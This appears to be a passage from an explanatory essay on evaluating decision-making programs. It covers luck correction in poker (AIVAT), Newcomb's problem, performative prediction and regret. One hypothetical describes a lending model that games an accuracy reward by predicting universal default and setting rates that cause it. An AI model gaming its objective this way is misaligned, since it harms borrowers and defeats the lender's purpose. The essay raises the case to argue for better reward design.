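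Duplicate play can even add noise. It helps when cards that are lucky for a player in one seat are unlucky for her in the other, because the luck then cancels. If her results with the two hands are positively correlated, replaying the deal gives less information than dealing a new one. In the three-player game, where a full duplicate requires playing each deal six times, the method raised the standard error for five of the nine programs.

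People are harder to test this way because they remember the cards. The organisers of two matches against a poker program therefore had two professionals play opposite sides of each deal and added their results together. This cut the standard error by about 25%, but it produced a score only for the team. In the first match the team lost clearly, although one of its members had roughly broken even. Davidson and colleagues instead compared each person's winnings with what a reference program won from the same cards when it played against itself. This cut the standard error of each player's result by about 18% in that match.

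A poker player's circumstances include how her opponent will respond to her bets, so two players dealt identical cards can still face different circumstances. When Alice and Bob play each other, they have different opponents. To satisfy Wells's condition exactly, an evaluator can have both of them play the same deals against a third program. If that program behaves the same way against both, any difference in their winnings comes from their policies.

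### Subtracting luck from the score

An evaluator can also leave the deals unequal and correct the scores afterwards. She needs a function V that estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position in the game. After each chance event, such as the dealing of a card, she subtracts the amount by which the event improved the player's prospects:

corrected score = reward − Σ [V(after the event) − average V over the events that might have happened]

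Suppose strong and weak starting hands are equally likely, and V is $30 for a strong hand and −$30 for a weak one. A player who gets a strong hand and wins $50 has a corrected score of $20. A player who gets a weak hand and loses $20 has a corrected score of $10, because she lost $10 less than expected.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the average corrected score equals the average reward even if V is a poor estimate, because each correction averages zero over many deals. This requires the evaluator to know the true probabilities of the chance events. A good V makes the scores less noisy. In their test, a program played 70,000 hands against itself, and the correction cut the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand.

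Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, extended the method in two ways. An evaluator who knows the probabilities with which a program randomises can also subtract the luck in the program's own choices. She can also average over the private cards the program might have held, because an opponent who couldn't see them would have acted the same way. AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68% in matches between programs and by 85% in a contest between the program DeepStack and 33 professionals. With the 85% cut, the same conclusions required 44 times fewer games. The table gives some of DeepStack's results with their 95% margins of error, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per game.

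| DeepStack's opponent | Uncorrected result | Luck-corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| All the professionals | 492 ± 220 | 486 ± 40 |

DeepStack lost chips to Lesnoy, but the corrected score is strong evidence that DeepStack was the better player. Against Sturc, the correction changed a loss into a small win that could still be due to chance. The overall average hardly changed, as we should expect if the correction removes noise without favouring either side.

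Another program, Pluribus, finished behind in chips after playing against five professionals at a time, but AIVAT still showed it to be superhuman. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept that result but use the same hands to show how an evaluator could misuse the method. By fitting V to the hands after play, they could make all 14 players appear to have won more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other choices of V, they got overwhelming statistical evidence both that Pluribus had won and that it had lost. AIVAT's guarantee holds only if the evaluator fixes V before seeing the data. Kim and Sandholm also show that giving less weight to hands where V is uncertain can reduce the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but may introduce some bias.

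### Which luck to subtract

Luck correction works in poker because the players' choices don't affect how the cards are dealt. AIVAT corrects only for events whose probabilities the evaluator knows, so if people learn to fear a program and fold more often against it, the extra winnings remain in its score.

In Newcomb's problem, an evaluator could try to treat the contents of the opaque box as a chance event. She would then need a probability that the box is full. She could use each woman's own probability (90% for Eva and 10% for Casey) or the same one for both, say 50%.

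| | Average received | Corrected with her own probability | Corrected with 50% for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva (one-boxes) | $900,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Casey (two-boxes) | $101,000 | $101,000 | $501,000 |

With separate probabilities, the correction removes the noise and leaves Eva $799,000 ahead. With a common probability, it puts Casey $1,000 ahead. Only the first method estimates what the two women will earn, because Zinkevich and colleagues' guarantee requires the true probabilities. Two-boxers will prefer the second method because it compares only the choices, but if the predictor responds to Eva's policy, this method also removes the policy's main effect. More data would make both estimates more precise without helping the evaluator choose between them.

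### Two standards for responsive environments

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice in *performative prediction*, where using a predictive model changes what it predicts. For example, a lender may charge higher interest to applicants it expects to default, and the higher payments may cause some of them to default. Researchers call a model *performatively stable* if it fits the data its own use produces, and *performatively optimal* if it does best once we count its effect on the data.

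We can state both standards for policies by adapting the notation from Chloe's proposals. Let R(π′ | π) be the average reward that policy π′ would collect in the circumstances that policy π brings about. Then

π is stable if R(π | π) ≥ R(π′ | π) for every policy π′

π is optimal if R(π | π) ≥ R(π′ | π′) for every policy π′

The first standard compares policies under fixed circumstances, while the second lets the circumstances change with the policy. The two agree if the environment doesn't depend on the policy. In a single repeated choice where the environment responds to the policy's probabilities, stability is the same as ratifiability, which Bell and colleagues found in the policies their programs could converge to.

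It is easier to look for a stable policy than an optimal one. An evaluator can record what happens under the current policy, work out which policy would have done best in those circumstances, switch to it and repeat. If the current policy is already the best in the circumstances recorded under it, it is stable. To find an optimal policy, she has to learn how the environment would respond to policies she is not using, which usually means using them widely and long enough for the environment to respond.

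The optimal policy is also only as good as the reward that defines it. Suppose the lender rewards its model only for accurate forecasts. The model might then achieve almost perfect accuracy by predicting that everyone will default and setting interest rates so high that they do. The lender would do better to reward the model for loans repaid.

### Regret and the policy that minimises it

To define regret over many rounds, suppose a program chooses A₁, A₂ and so on up to A_T in circumstances K₁ to K_T. Its average regret is

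max over B of (1/T) Σ [u(BK_t) − u(A_tK_t)]

This is how much more the program would have earned per round by always taking the best single option B in the same circumstances. In the long run, a fixed policy π has a regret of

max over B of R(B | π) − R(π | π)

so a policy has zero regret exactly when it is stable. In Newcomb's problem, Eva's regret is $1,000 per round, the amount that Chloe would say she squanders, and Casey's is zero.

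Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to p, the probability that the program chooses the first option. That option pays ¼ + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more. The program's average reward is therefore

¼ + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4

Subtracting this from what the second option pays leaves a regret of p²/4.

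| Probability of first option (p) | First option pays | Second option pays | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Reward and regret both rise with p. The policy that always takes the second option has the least regret, but it also earns the least reward. Its regret is zero because it makes both options equally poor. The same policy scores best on another common measure, the best available reward divided by the reward received.

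A two-boxer may accept this verdict, since the second option never pays less than the first. She will find it harder to defend regret as a measure in a variant that Oesterheld and colleagues also describe, where both options pay ¼ + p/2. Every policy then has zero regret, so the measure ranks them all equally, although always taking the first option earns three times as much as never taking it. She can't object that the richer program forgoes an extra payment, because the two options pay the same.

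Regret does have the advantage of adjusting for unequal opportunities that have nothing to do with policy. In Bluecomb, for example, it correctly ranks Green's policy above that of the much richer Blue. A program can also keep its regret low in environments where it can't guarantee a high reward. If it can randomise independently of the rewards, some learning methods bring its average regret down to zero even against an adversary. But no method can guarantee the highest total reward in every responsive environment, because a single experiment might permanently worsen the program's opportunities.

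The guarantee depends on randomising. In the simplified Adversarial Offer, a program that doesn't randomise has a regret of ½ whatever it chooses, because the option it rejects would always have yielded ½ more. Oesterheld and colleagues admit that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice. To foresee the result, an adversary would need the program's source code, the exact state of its random-number generator and any unpredictable input such as video. They still find it odd for a theory of rational choice to depend on the ability to randomise.

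Their objection is strongest against an evaluator who uses regret to decide which policy to deploy. If the environment will respond to her decision, she has no reason to prefer the policy that earns 0.25 to the one that earns 0.75, even if she is a causal reasoner. The objection is weaker against someone who uses regret to judge an act after the predictor has made its prediction, as Chloe wanted to do.

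### A constructed comparison

Suppose a company has trained two programs, Tough and Mild, to buy supplies. Tough often rejects a supplier's offer, while Mild usually accepts. Tough saves the company an average of $70 per order and Mild saves $50, but suppliers have been making Tough better offers. To find out why Tough saves more, an evaluator has each program also decide on the offers made to the other. The figures are invented, and the bold ones are the savings the company originally observed.

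| | Offers made to Tough | Offers made to Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Tough decides | **$70** | $30 |
| Mild decides | $80 | **$50** |

The two bold cells show only that Tough saves $20 more than Mild. We can use the lower-left cell to split this gap into the effects of decisions and offers. With Tough's offers, Mild would save $80, so Tough's decisions save $10 less than Mild's would, while Tough's offers are worth $30 more to Mild than its own. We can also split the gap using the upper-right cell. With Mild's offers, Tough's decisions save $20 less than Mild's, while Tough's own offers are worth $40 more to it than Mild's. Both splits are correct. They differ by $10 because Tough turns down more poor offers and so gains more than Mild does when the offers improve.

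Mild therefore makes better decisions with either set of offers. But the table does not show why suppliers treated Tough better, and the company needs to know this before it decides which program to use. To find out, the evaluator can assign the programs at random to new branches before any supplier makes an offer, as in Greene's trial of decision theories. Suppliers may have been responding to Tough's reputation for walking away. If so, Tough will get better offers at its new branches too, and will still save $20 more per order than Mild. Or Tough may just have started in a region with generous suppliers. If half the new branches have such suppliers, Mild will save $15 more per order, averaging $65 to Tough's $50.

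The evaluator can fill in the other two cells only if she can swap the programs after suppliers have made their offers. If suppliers learn of the swap, they may change their offers, and she will no longer be testing Mild with offers meant for Tough. Even if they don't learn of it at first, they will eventually notice that the program is accepting more offers. The $80 is therefore what Mild would save before suppliers noticed.

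The exchange is impossible if the environment responds to the decision the agent will actually make. A perfect predictor who fills the opaque box only for one-boxers would also foresee an exchange of programs, so no trial would include a one-boxer with an empty box or a two-boxer with a full one. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, both cases occur, but the people he gets wrong may be unusual in other ways. With a perfect predictor, an evaluator can still assign the policies before the forecast and measure the total gap in reward. To divide that gap between choices and opportunities, she has to calculate the rewards in the two missing cases from the rules of the problem.
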